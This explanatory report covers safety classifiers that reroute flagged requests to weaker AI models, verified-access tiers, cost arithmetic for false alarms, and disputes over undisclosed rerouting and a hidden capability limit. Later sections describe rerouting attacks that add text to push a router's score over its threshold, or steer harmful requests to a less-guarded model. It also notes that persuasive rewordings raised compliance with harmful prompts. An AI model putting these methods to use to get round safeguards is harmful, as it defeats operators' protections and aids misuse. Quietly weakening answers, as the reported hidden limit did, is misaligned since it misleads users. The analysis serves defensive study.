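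In August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier by rewriting its "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and retraining it on new examples. Everyday health questions now mostly stay with Fable, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback model. Anthropic also keeps a safety margin, so the classifier flags some requests that are very likely harmless.

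Distillation is harder to handle with a fallback. Anthropic blocks requests for a model to reproduce its internal reasoning, which a competitor could use as training material. If a weaker Claude model reproduced its own reasoning instead, an honest user wouldn't get what they asked for, and a competitor would still get something useful. That is probably why Anthropic blocks these requests outright on Opus 5 and 5.5. Users can still ask Claude to explain an answer.

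The restriction on developing advanced language models covers a small set of tasks, such as writing low-level code for certain AI chips. Anthropic connects this restriction to commercial terms that limit the use of Claude to build competing models. So at least one of these categories protects the company's business as well as, or instead of, the public.

The published tests provide more evidence about Fable's classifiers than about the fallback. At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. But for that test, the company set Fable to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards. The result therefore doesn't show how far an attacker could get with Opus 4.8's answers, either alone or combined with Fable's answers to the steps its classifiers let through.

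Opus 4.8 can do some of this work. When Anthropic investigated a reported way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, it found that Opus 4.8 and other weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* presents this as reassurance that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Anthropic's strongest models. It also means that an attacker loses little capability on tasks like these when requests fall back to a weaker model.

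### Wider access for verified users

A classifier can detect what someone asks for but not what they intend to do with it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to fix the code or from a thief who has stolen it. Both companies therefore relax their safeguards for users whose identity and work they have checked.

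OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. At first, any logged-in user could use the model's advanced cyber abilities, but users who often made high-risk dual-use requests had to verify their identity to keep access. Verified users could do work such as penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. OpenAI continued to monitor these users and could withdraw their access.

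The programme now has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Approval for Blue is specific to a person or service, a model and a product. Red gives access to specialist models and requires separate approval. Developers who use GPT-6 Cyber must also specify in advance which internet addresses their requests will come from.

Anthropic offers verified users Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of access for cybersecurity with three tiers, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

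| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

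Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system with traffic until it stops working), physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Classifiers may still block permitted work by approved users. Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for their own research.

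Verification moves some of the risk from the classifier to the approval process. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that a malicious user might still obtain trusted access. Someone could also steal an approved user's credentials. Anthropic already requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys, the codes that identify their software, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will no longer accept long-lived keys.

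Approved organisations can't pass their access on to customers. A security firm needs separate approval to use Claude in work for its clients, and only its own staff may give the model instructions. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model, because it wouldn't have checked the people writing the prompts.

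## What does it cost to send a request to the wrong model?

Verified access spares some professionals from false alarms, but most users still depend on a router or classifier choosing well. A wrong choice can waste money, produce a poor answer or let a harmful one through. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang and colleagues tested four difficulty routers and also each of the two models on its own, so we can compare the size of these losses.

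| Test | GPT-4o (strong) | Mixtral-8x7B (weak) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 harmful prompts: harmful answers | 10.4% | 76% | 65.6 points |
| 100 school mathematics problems: right answers | 58% | 14% | 44 points |
| 100 multiple-choice questions: right answers | 73% | 60% | 13 points |

The first row gives the share of answers that an automated judge classed as harmful. The 250 prompts were 50 questions, each in one plain and four disguised versions. Sending three of these prompts to Mixtral instead of GPT-4o would add about two harmful answers, while misrouting about eight multiple-choice questions would lose one right answer.

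### Dangerous requests that look easy

A difficulty router's score doesn't measure danger, so a dangerous request that looks easy goes to the less guarded model. Kassem and colleagues found that such routers don't measure difficulty very well either. The open-source router that sent only 4% of the harmful prompts to GPT-4o also sent it every simple translation and every single-operation arithmetic problem in a test set. It therefore paid for the strong model on tasks the weak one would have done just as well, while saving money by sending most harmful prompts to the weak one, which complied with all of them.

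Kassem and colleagues concluded that the routers choose a model mostly by the type of request. Even simple mathematics and code requests go to the strong model, while writing tasks tend to go to the weak one. The mathematics results from Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. When each of their routers sent half of the problems to each model, the four services got between 33 and 38 out of 100 right, and choosing at random would have averaged 36.

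The training data may explain why harmful prompts look easy. Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of the 48 harmful prompts that one router sent to the weak model closely resembled requests in its training data. If a strong model refuses a harmful request and a weak one complies, people voting between the two answers may well prefer the weak model's. A router trained on those votes would learn that the strong model has little advantage on such requests. This mechanism is a guess, but it fits the results.

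The harm from misrouting also depends on how the request is worded. GPT-4o refused every plain harmful prompt but complied with 60% of those rewritten as persuasive arguments, while the weak model, Mistral-7B, complied with every prompt of either kind. Sending a prompt to Mistral-7B instead of GPT-4o therefore turned a refusal into a harmful answer for every plain prompt, but for only 40% of the persuasive ones.

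Bhatti and Vaddina studied a wider range of models, drawing pairs from 44 models and looking at the answers to 393 harmful requests. Choosing within each pair by coin toss gave harmful answers 33% of the time. Always using the model that was safer overall gave 22%, and a perfect choice for each request would have given 16%. About two-thirds of the possible improvement came from always using the safer model, which doesn't require a router.

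### When ChatGPT's switcher failed

The best-known case of misrouting affected the quality of answers rather than safety. GPT-5's automatic switcher, which chose between quick and reasoning models, broke around the model's launch on 7 August 2025. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that it had been out of service for part of the day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Hard questions had presumably gone to a quick model. The models had not changed, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem. Altman did not say how many requests were affected.

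In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users, as The Decoder reported. Free users then got a quick model unless they chose a reasoning model. The switcher can no longer send their easy questions to a slow and expensive model. But someone who doesn't realise that a question is hard, or doesn't know they can choose a reasoning model, will get the quick model's answer. A fixed default still misroutes some requests, and the operator can't attribute those mistakes to a router or reduce them by improving one.

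### When to reroute a request that might be dangerous

A safety router can make two kinds of mistake. It can raise a false alarm, so that a harmless request gets a weaker answer or a refusal, or it can miss a dangerous request and leave it with the strong model. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed case, and p the probability that a particular request is dangerous. Rerouting the request costs (1 − p)F on average, because it is a mistake only if the request is harmless. Leaving the request where it is costs pM. Rerouting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which is the same as

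$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a missed case is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for rerouting is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the request is harmful. An operator can therefore be right to reroute requests that are almost certainly harmless. Anthropic gives this kind of reason for launching Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It expected many false alarms but thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

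The harm from a false alarm depends on what the user gets instead of the strong model's answer. Suppose refusing a harmless request does 10 units of harm, answering it with a weaker model does 1, and leaving a dangerous request with the strong model does 10,000 on average. If the service refuses flagged requests, the threshold for flagging is a 10/10,010 chance that the request is dangerous, or about 0.1%.

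A fallback model may partly help with a dangerous request, so rerouting doesn't prevent all of the damage. If the fallback model's answers do 500 units of damage on average, rerouting prevents 9,500, so M is 9,500 and the threshold is 1/9,501, or about 0.01%. With a usable fallback, the operator can justify a broader classifier that flags requests only a tenth as likely to be dangerous.

This argument fails if the fallback model is nearly as dangerous as the strong one. If its answers did 9,500 units of damage, rerouting would prevent only 500. The threshold would then be 1/501, or 0.2%, twice the threshold for refusal. A fallback justifies a broader classifier only if it reduces the harm from a false alarm by a larger proportion than it reduces the damage prevented. OpenAI's first fallback in Codex, GPT-5.2, may not meet this condition, because it matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in some tests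 of hacking ability.

Refusal is still better for requests that are likely enough to be dangerous. With the original figures, in which the fallback model does 500 units of damage, refusing has a lower expected loss than falling back once p exceeds 9/509, or about 1.8%. Anthropic's system works roughly like this, because the fallback model has its own safeguards and can refuse the worst requests.

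The choice of fallback model also affects F. Bhatti and Vaddina found that the least harmful of their 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A service that sent flagged requests to the least harmful model would turn more of its false alarms into refusals.

Applying the rule is harder than deriving it. The classifier's score can be used as p only if about 1% of the requests that score 1% are dangerous, and likewise for other scores. How bad a rare catastrophe would be is mostly a matter of judgement, so two companies with equally good classifiers could reasonably choose very different thresholds.

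### One million requests

Dangerous requests are rare, so most flagged requests will be harmless even if the classifier is accurate. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier flags 95% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

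The classifier catches 95 dangerous requests, misses 5 and reroutes 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 106 flagged requests is dangerous. With the same classifier but only 10 dangerous requests in the million, the figure would be about 1 in 1,050.

Despite these numbers, the classifier may still be worth using. Under the decision rule, rerouting everything it flags is worthwhile if a missed case is at least 105 times as bad as a false alarm. That condition is easily met if the danger is a biological weapon and a false alarm means a slightly worse answer about a virus.

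The same million requests show why fallback favours a broader classifier. Suppose the operator could lower the threshold so that the classifier detects 98% of dangerous requests but also flags 3% of harmless ones. The table uses the costs from the earlier example: 10 for refusing a harmless request, 1 for answering it with the fallback model, 10,000 for missing a dangerous request and 500 for answering one with the fallback model.

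| Classifier | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost with refusal | Total cost with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Narrow (95% detection) | 5 | 9,999 | 149,990 | 107,499 |
| Broad (98% detection) | 2 | 29,997 | 319,970 | 98,997 |

If the service refuses flagged requests, the broad classifier's total cost is more than twice the narrow one's, because nearly 20,000 more people get no answer. If the service sends flagged requests to a fallback model instead, the broad classifier's cost is slightly lower than the narrow one's. Nearly half of that cost comes from dangerous requests that the broad classifier caught but the fallback model answered.

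### False alarms in practice

Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, and said that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. At launch, it reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, counting both correct and mistaken ones. If false alarms occurred at random, a rate of 1% per request would affect 4.9% of sessions with five requests each. The false-alarm rate in the million-request example is therefore plausible.

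False alarms are concentrated among people who work on restricted subjects, which an average over all sessions doesn't show. Someone who uses Fable to edit poetry may never see a fallback, while at launch a biologist would have seen one on most work questions. Even after the August update, Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic defends the broad classifier by saying that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the safeguards improved. That would have denied Fable to everyone, including the large majority whose requests never trigger a fallback. The argument is sound, but it justifies a broad classifier only until a narrower one of similar strength is available.

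The rate has changed several times since June. Montti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that Fable 5 returned from a suspension on 1 July with a new classifier that could cause more false alarms. The figure of under 5% predates that classifier. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's testing.

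In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions with the release of Fable 5.1. This matches the August figure, so it may be the same improvement rather than a further one.

The latest figures, from November, appear in Pogorelec (2026), *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer requests blocked than its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in those two areas, the three percentages imply that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. If the September figure did repeat the August one, and traffic was similar in each test, biology fallbacks would now be at roughly 9% of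 their level before the August update.

OpenAI has published less about how often its safeguards are wrong. It warns developers that its API's cybersecurity checks may flag legitimate security work, and it expects the checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, but it gives no rate. Most of the public evidence about Codex comes from users.

In February 2026, a bug led OpenAI to flag some Codex users for cyber abuse by mistake. On 12 February, a paying user started a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). Codex had worked normally in the morning but felt different and much slower in the afternoon. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The bug may explain this case, and OpenAI appears to have fixed it. But a commenter in the same discussion reported that the switching had returned,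 even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

False alarms continued after the February incident. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a practitioner's guide, describes complaints from April that routine user-interface work and an entry for a machine-learning competition had been flagged. Code that handles logins or cookies is a common trigger because it resembles code for stealing passwords. These complaints show that false alarms happened, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar tasks weren't flagged.

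The guide also shows how one false alarm can affect many requests, since repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute everything from an account. GPT-5.2 was also stricter about security topics, so a programmer doing legitimate work might get a refusal instead of a weaker answer. An operator using the decision rule should include all these later requests in F, along with the one that set off the classifier.

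The fallback figures leave out users who choose a weaker model to avoid being rerouted. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* advises people who do security reviews to choose GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model less likely to trigger rerouting. A user who follows this advice gives up the stronger model before any request is rerouted, so OpenAI records no false alarm.

### Missed cases

The number of fallbacks contains almost no information about missed cases. In the million-request example, 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct. If the classifier caught none of the dangerous requests, the number of flags would fall by less than 1%. Fallbacks could therefore drop by 55% or 85% whether detection improved, worsened or stayed the same.

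Even a small loss of detection could outweigh a large drop in false alarms. Suppose an update to the narrow classifier cut false alarms by 85%, from 9,999 to about 1,500, but also lowered detection from 95% to 90%. About 8,500 fewer people would get a weaker answer, but the service would miss 5 more dangerous requests. The update would help only if a missed request were less than about 1,700 times as bad as a false alarm. With the weights given to the two errors earlier, it would make the service worse.

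Anthropic says it checked that the retrained biology classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content. Pogorelec reports that the company says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. These statements are somewhat reassuring, but neither includes a detection rate.

Tests with known harmful requests give some evidence on detection. Anthropic reports that an outside partner sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, and that the model complied with none of them. This is a good result for plain requests, but it is weaker evidence about real misuse, which may be split over many messages.

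Tests can also overstate detection if the dangerous requests resemble the training data. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how well a program could predict from a request's text whether a given model would answer it harmfully. They paired requests the model had answered harmfully with requests it had answered safely. When the training data included the same categories of harm, the program gave the harmfully answered request a higher score in about 86% of pairs. For categories absent from the training data, the figure fell to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Using a much larger language model to read the requests raised that 65% only to 69%.

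Their program predicted how particular models would behave, which is a different task from recognising a dangerous subject, so a company's classifiers may do much better. The drop still matters because the most worrying missed cases are likely to involve attack methods that nobody thought to include in the training data.

Real traffic is harder to learn from. People who get a worse answer because of a false alarm often notice and complain, as the Codex users did, but someone who gets dangerous help from the strong model has no reason to report it. In the million-request example, the 5 missed cases are among 989,906 unflagged requests, so a reviewer picking requests at random from that group would read about 198,000 for each missed case.

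A second detector can narrow the search. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused. The assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

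On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The last two figures are close to the 95% and 1% in the worked example, but they measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so any kind of misuse that both overlook doesn't count as a miss.

More importantly, self-assessment uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. The result doesn't show how many cases those methods missed, how serious they were or whether they fell in the areas that trigger a fallback. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This gives it some chance of finding a missed case, but only after the user has received the answer.

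The number of missed cases can't be calculated from a detection rate alone, even a reliable one. A classifier that catches 95% of dangerous requests misses 5 if a million requests include 100 dangerous ones, but 500 if they include 10,000. Outside readers of the published figures have no good way to tell which number of dangerous requests is closer to the truth.

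## Should people be told when another model answers?

The Codex users who complained about false alarms could do so only because they had found out which model was answering. Two disputes concerned whether a company owes its users that information, one over ChatGPT in September 2025 and the other over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### Emotional messages to GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 of the early posts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many people still using GPT-4o that autumn had therefore chosen it over a newer model.

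On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it planned to reroute ChatGPT conversations that showed acute distress. On 27 September, users reported that another model was answering some of their messages, although nothing in the chat itself marked a switch. The evidence was in the technical data that accompanies each reply, where Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, found the name of a model that OpenAI had not documented, "gpt-5-chat-safety".

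Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI had started testing a safety router (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The router judged each message separately and might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Turley compared this to sending hard questions to a reasoning model, and said ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

OpenAI had good reasons to want a different model in these conversations. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*, critics blamed GPT-4o's agreeableness for feeding users' delusions, and the company faced a wrongful death lawsuit after a teenage boy who had talked to ChatGPT for months died by suicide. These are reasons for switching models, but Turley gave none for switching without a notice.

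Users objected to the secrecy and to how often the router switched models. The Decoder pointed out that "sensitive and emotional topics" covers far more than acute distress. In Lex's records, the request "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the selected model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. (Nexus was Lex's name for the chatbot.) The second message shows no sign of distress, but this is one user's log of 48 exchanges, and a single pair of messages can't show which words mattered. A user on OpenAI's forum, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, reported a switch after asking about an imaginary company's internal politics.

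Paying subscribers also complained that they couldn't turn the router off, according to Samaa TV's *OpenAI faces backlash over ChatGPT model switching rules*. Some accused OpenAI of treating adults like children. Lex, a user, argued that supplying a different model from the one selected could be a deceptive trade practice under Australian consumer law, though this is a legal theory and not a ruling.

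Wu's study of 61,846 posts tagged #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026 gives some idea of what the protesters wanted. Of these posts, 27,560 contained an explicit demand. In about 46% of those, users wanted OpenAI to disclose, explain or answer for its decisions. In 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o, and in 21% they opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, including routing. A language model classified the demands, and Wu hasn't yet tested how reliably it did so. The hashtag also selects for people who were already angry.

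A notice alone would probably not have ended the dispute. Among the posts opposing interventions, 39% argued that the alternatives weren't equivalent to GPT-4o, and only 15% appealed to users' rights. Many of the people objecting thought the substitute gave worse answers, and labelling those answers would not have changed their minds.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it was open about most of its safeguards. In the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it promised to tell users every time a flagged request fell back to Opus 4.8.

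Anthropic left one further safeguard out of the announcement and described it only in the model's 319-page system card, which reports safety tests. It applied to work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original passage. Fable would answer less effectively instead of falling back to another model, and users would not see this safeguard. Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the prompt before the model read it, adding "steering vectors" to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, and retraining a small part of the model.

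Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Some reports confused this measure with the visible fallbacks. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described Fable as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, and said that the documentation didn't disclose the restriction. In fact Anthropic had disclosed it, though in an obscure place, and Fable did not switch requests to Opus 4.8. A rule that only required naming the serving model would therefore not have alerted users to the weakened answer, because the label would have accurately read "Fable 5".

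Critics objected within hours, including AI safety experts usually sympathetic to Anthropic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. By the next day, Anthropic had decided to make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other areas, and the API would return a reason for each refusal.

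### Does hiding a safeguard spare harmless work?

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's developer team explained the original decision to hide the safeguard. The team said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, so the company could release the model sooner and with very few false alarms.

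Suppose a classifier flags every request that scores above 0.8. If a notice appears after each flag, someone can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, which shows that the last version got through. To guard against this, the company might have to lower the threshold to 0.6, which would also flag harmless requests that score 0.7. Without a notice, the person can't easily tell which wording worked, so the threshold can stay at 0.8.

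The weakness of concealment is that a rival laboratory can test an answer about training infrastructure by running Fable's code, measuring its speed and comparing it with code from another model. This takes longer than reading a notice, so concealment still slows probing. But a laboratory with plenty of computing power can run the comparison, while a student probably can't. Anthropic had also announced the measure in the system card, so its competitors knew to look for it. The hidden limit might well have misled honest users for longer than the rivals it was aimed at.

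When Anthropic made its safeguard for frontier model development visible, it warned that users might see more false alarms. By September 2026, however, it listed this area among the three where its classifiers had the lowest false-alarm rates. The visible safeguard evidently didn't have to stay broad for long. But Anthropic has published only that comparison between areas, with no rate for the visible or hidden version, so the hidden one may have been even more precise. A low false-alarm rate could also mean that the visible classifier misses more of the requests it should catch.

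The claim about time is harder to judge. Anthropic began replacing the hidden measure within days, which suggests it could have launched with a visible one after a short delay. But it suspended all access to Fable on 12 June because of a US government directive, so people had barely used the first visible version before the company got several more weeks to work on it.

Secrecy is also not the only way to discourage probing, since Anthropic now charges for refusals in this area.

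### What users lose when they don't know

A programmer who sees that Opus 4.8 answered can check the work more carefully, reword the request or switch to another company's model. If Fable gives a deliberately weakened answer under its own name, the programmer may spend days looking for a mistake in their own code. Goldman reports that critics thought this broke a basic expectation that a tool either does what someone asks or makes clear that it won't.

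The figure of 0.03% understates the problem for the people affected. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would have weakened the answers to roughly 30% of their requests. They probably send much more than average, which would lower the share, but it would still be far above 0.03%. Anyone doing AI research with Fable also had reason to suspect the limit when they got a bad answer, even if the cause was an ordinary error.

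Hidden changes can also go wrong in ways only the company can see. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that early prototypes of the limit caused repeated reasoning failures. If the company had not fixed the problem before launch, users would have had no way to connect the failures with a safeguard.

Outsiders also need to know when a safeguard has acted so they can measure its errors. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks, while the same model without the extra safeguards scored 88%. Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts, which probably explains most of the difference. Without a record of the fallbacks, Fable would have looked like a slightly weaker model.

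The events in June fit this objection. On launch day, users were posting examples of the cybersecurity and biology fallbacks, many of which were apparently false alarms. The protest over the hidden limit, by contrast, began with a paragraph in the system card. This is weak evidence that users would never have detected the limit from the answers, because it was in force so briefly that they had little chance to do so.

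Making the safeguard visible did not settle whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the restriction legitimate and the concealment a serious mistake. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, had asked on launch day why Anthropic didn't use a visible classifier for AI research as it did elsewhere. Two days later he credited the company with acting quickly but wrote in Interconnects that the change did not fully repair the broken trust.

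### Four forms of notice

| Form of notice | Example | What a user can do with it | Who or what it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on the answer | Claude apps | Recheck the answer, reword the request, report a false alarm | Changes to a model that keeps its name |
| Field in the API response | Anthropic's API | Have software record the switch, retry or warn someone | People whose app doesn't pass the information on |
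| Disclosure on asking | ChatGPT, September 2025 | Check a suspicion | Anyone who doesn't think to ask |
| Statement in a system card | Fable 5's hidden limit | Avoid the model for a whole type of work | Whether a particular answer was affected |

A label is the most useful of these to an ordinary user because it comes with the answer and takes no effort. To cover a case like Fable's hidden limit, the label would have to both name the model and describe any deliberate weakening.

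The API field works well for developers, but it leaves them to decide whether to tell their users which model answered. If a company builds a tutoring app on Fable and sets up a fallback to Opus, students won't know when Opus has answered unless the app shows them.

Telling users which model answered only when they ask can mislead them if a router judges each message separately. The question "Which model wrote that?" is a new message, and a different model may answer it. That model might truthfully identify itself but be wrong about which model wrote the earlier answer. According to The Decoder, questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness could themselves trigger the router.

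A model's answers about itself also depend on instructions that the user can't see. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether chatbots disclose that they are AI. When instructed to hide it, every text system disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. OpenAI is not known to have instructed ChatGPT to hide model names, but a label generated by the service rather than the model would avoid the problem.

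A system card is little help to someone wondering whether another model wrote a particular answer, but that paragraph gave critics the information they needed to object.

### May users switch rerouting off?

In September 2025, ChatGPT users could not turn off automatic switching to another model. Users of the Claude apps can, but the app then pauses flagged requests and the safeguard stays in place. They have a say in which model answers, but they can't get Fable's answer to a flagged request. Anthropic's system card also mentions some Claude interfaces where fallback is automatic and users can't change it, although the software still records each switch.

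This kind of off switch suits a programmer, who may prefer rewording a request to having a weaker model edit the code. It would be bad for someone in acute distress, because the conversation would stop when they most needed a reply. A full off switch, which sent every message to GPT-4o, would remove the protection from the people most attached to that model, some of whom may be the people OpenAI was most worried about.

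None of this justifies leaving out the label. Few people in distress are trying to defeat a classifier, so the argument about probing barely applies to them. A notice could still hurt if it read like a diagnosis, and Lex complained that OpenAI's talk of "acute distress" had already cast every rerouted user as a possible crisis case. A notice that only named the model that answered would avoid that. For users like Lex, whose messages showed no distress, a more accurate trigger would help more than an off switch. Labels would help OpenAI improve the trigger, because users could see which mistakes to report.

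## Can an input be written to steer the router, and what defends against it?

A user who can see which model answered can work out what makes a router switch, and may have a reason to exploit it. A rerouting attack is an input written to make a router choose the model the attacker wants. It violates what Shafran and colleagues call control-plane integrity. The control plane is the part of a service that decides which models to call, and it has integrity if no user's input can subvert those decisions.

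### A policy that no input should break

The definition starts from a policy, which is a rule about the router's choices over a whole batch of requests. For requests x₁ to x_q, one such policy is

$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} \mathbb{1}\big[R(x_j) = \text{strong}\big] \le \varepsilon$$

The strong model may answer at most a share ε of the requests, so with ε at 0.5 it may answer at most half. An attacker breaks the router's integrity by writing requests that push the share above ε. This is easier when the requests can be nonsense than when the attacker has real questions and must alter them without making the answers worse.

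A threshold doesn't enforce such a policy, because the share of requests it sends to the strong model changes with the mix of requests. Before running any attacks, Shafran and colleagues found that thresholds sending half of Chatbot Arena's requests to the strong model sent about 98% of multiple-choice and mathematics questions there.

Most research on hostile inputs is about making a model give a wrong or forbidden answer. A rerouting attack can harm the operator even if the strong model answers correctly, because the operator pays for using that model.

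### What attackers want and what they know

Some attackers want to run up the operator's bill, and others want the expensive model at the cheap price. Suppose an app charges 1 cent per request and the strong model costs it 3 cents. The app makes money only because a cheap model answers most requests. A user who steers every request to the strong model pays 1 cent for 3 cents' worth of computation, and the app loses the other 2 cents.

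An attacker might also want other people to get worse answers. Zhang and colleagues, who built the detector RerouteGuard, assume that this attacker intercepts requests on their way to the service and adds text to them. Such an attacker could also change the question itself, so rerouting would not be the victim's main concern. A more plausible method is to trick users into submitting the text themselves, which Shafran and colleagues leave to future work. Steering can also weaken safeguards by sending a harmful request to a model that is less likely to refuse it.

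Attackers differ in how much they know about the router. Those with full knowledge have its internal parameters. Those with partial knowledge can see the scores it gives, or perhaps only which model it picks. Those with no knowledge have to rely on other routers or on a general sense of what hard requests look like.

### Why a score can be pushed over a threshold

A learned router scores a request using patterns that were associated with strong-model wins in its training data. Adding text that shares patterns with hard requests might raise the score of the question about boiling an egg from 0.2 to 0.5, past the threshold of 0.4, without making the question harder. The strong model can usually ignore the added text. In tests by Shafran and colleagues, models occasionally remarked on it but very rarely refused to answer.

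Routers are cheap to run, since an expensive one would use up the money that routing saves. An attacker with a copy of the router can therefore try many variations of an input at little cost.

Shafran and colleagues found that telling the router a request was complex didn't work well, presumably because their routers score text and don't follow instructions. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) nevertheless calls such instructions a "very real" problem. They may work better on a router that is itself a chat model.

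Zhang and colleagues examined how the largest of the four RouteLLM routers, the one based on Llama 3 8B, represents requests internally. They compared 1,129 simple requests and 1,156 complex ones, with and without text added to steer the router. The steered requests formed a compact cluster, well away from the ordinary simple requests and closer to the complex ones. This explains why the router misjudges them and suggests that a detector could learn to recognise them.

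An attack on one router often works on another because both have learned similar patterns from similar data. All four RouteLLM routers, for example, learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For each request, Shafran and colleagues used one of these routers to craft added text, then tried it on the other three. Among open-ended questions originally sent to the weak model, between 48% and 100% moved to the strong one, depending on the pair of routers. For multiple-choice questions the range was 11% to 96%, so an attacker can't count on text crafted for one router working on another.

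### Success against research routers

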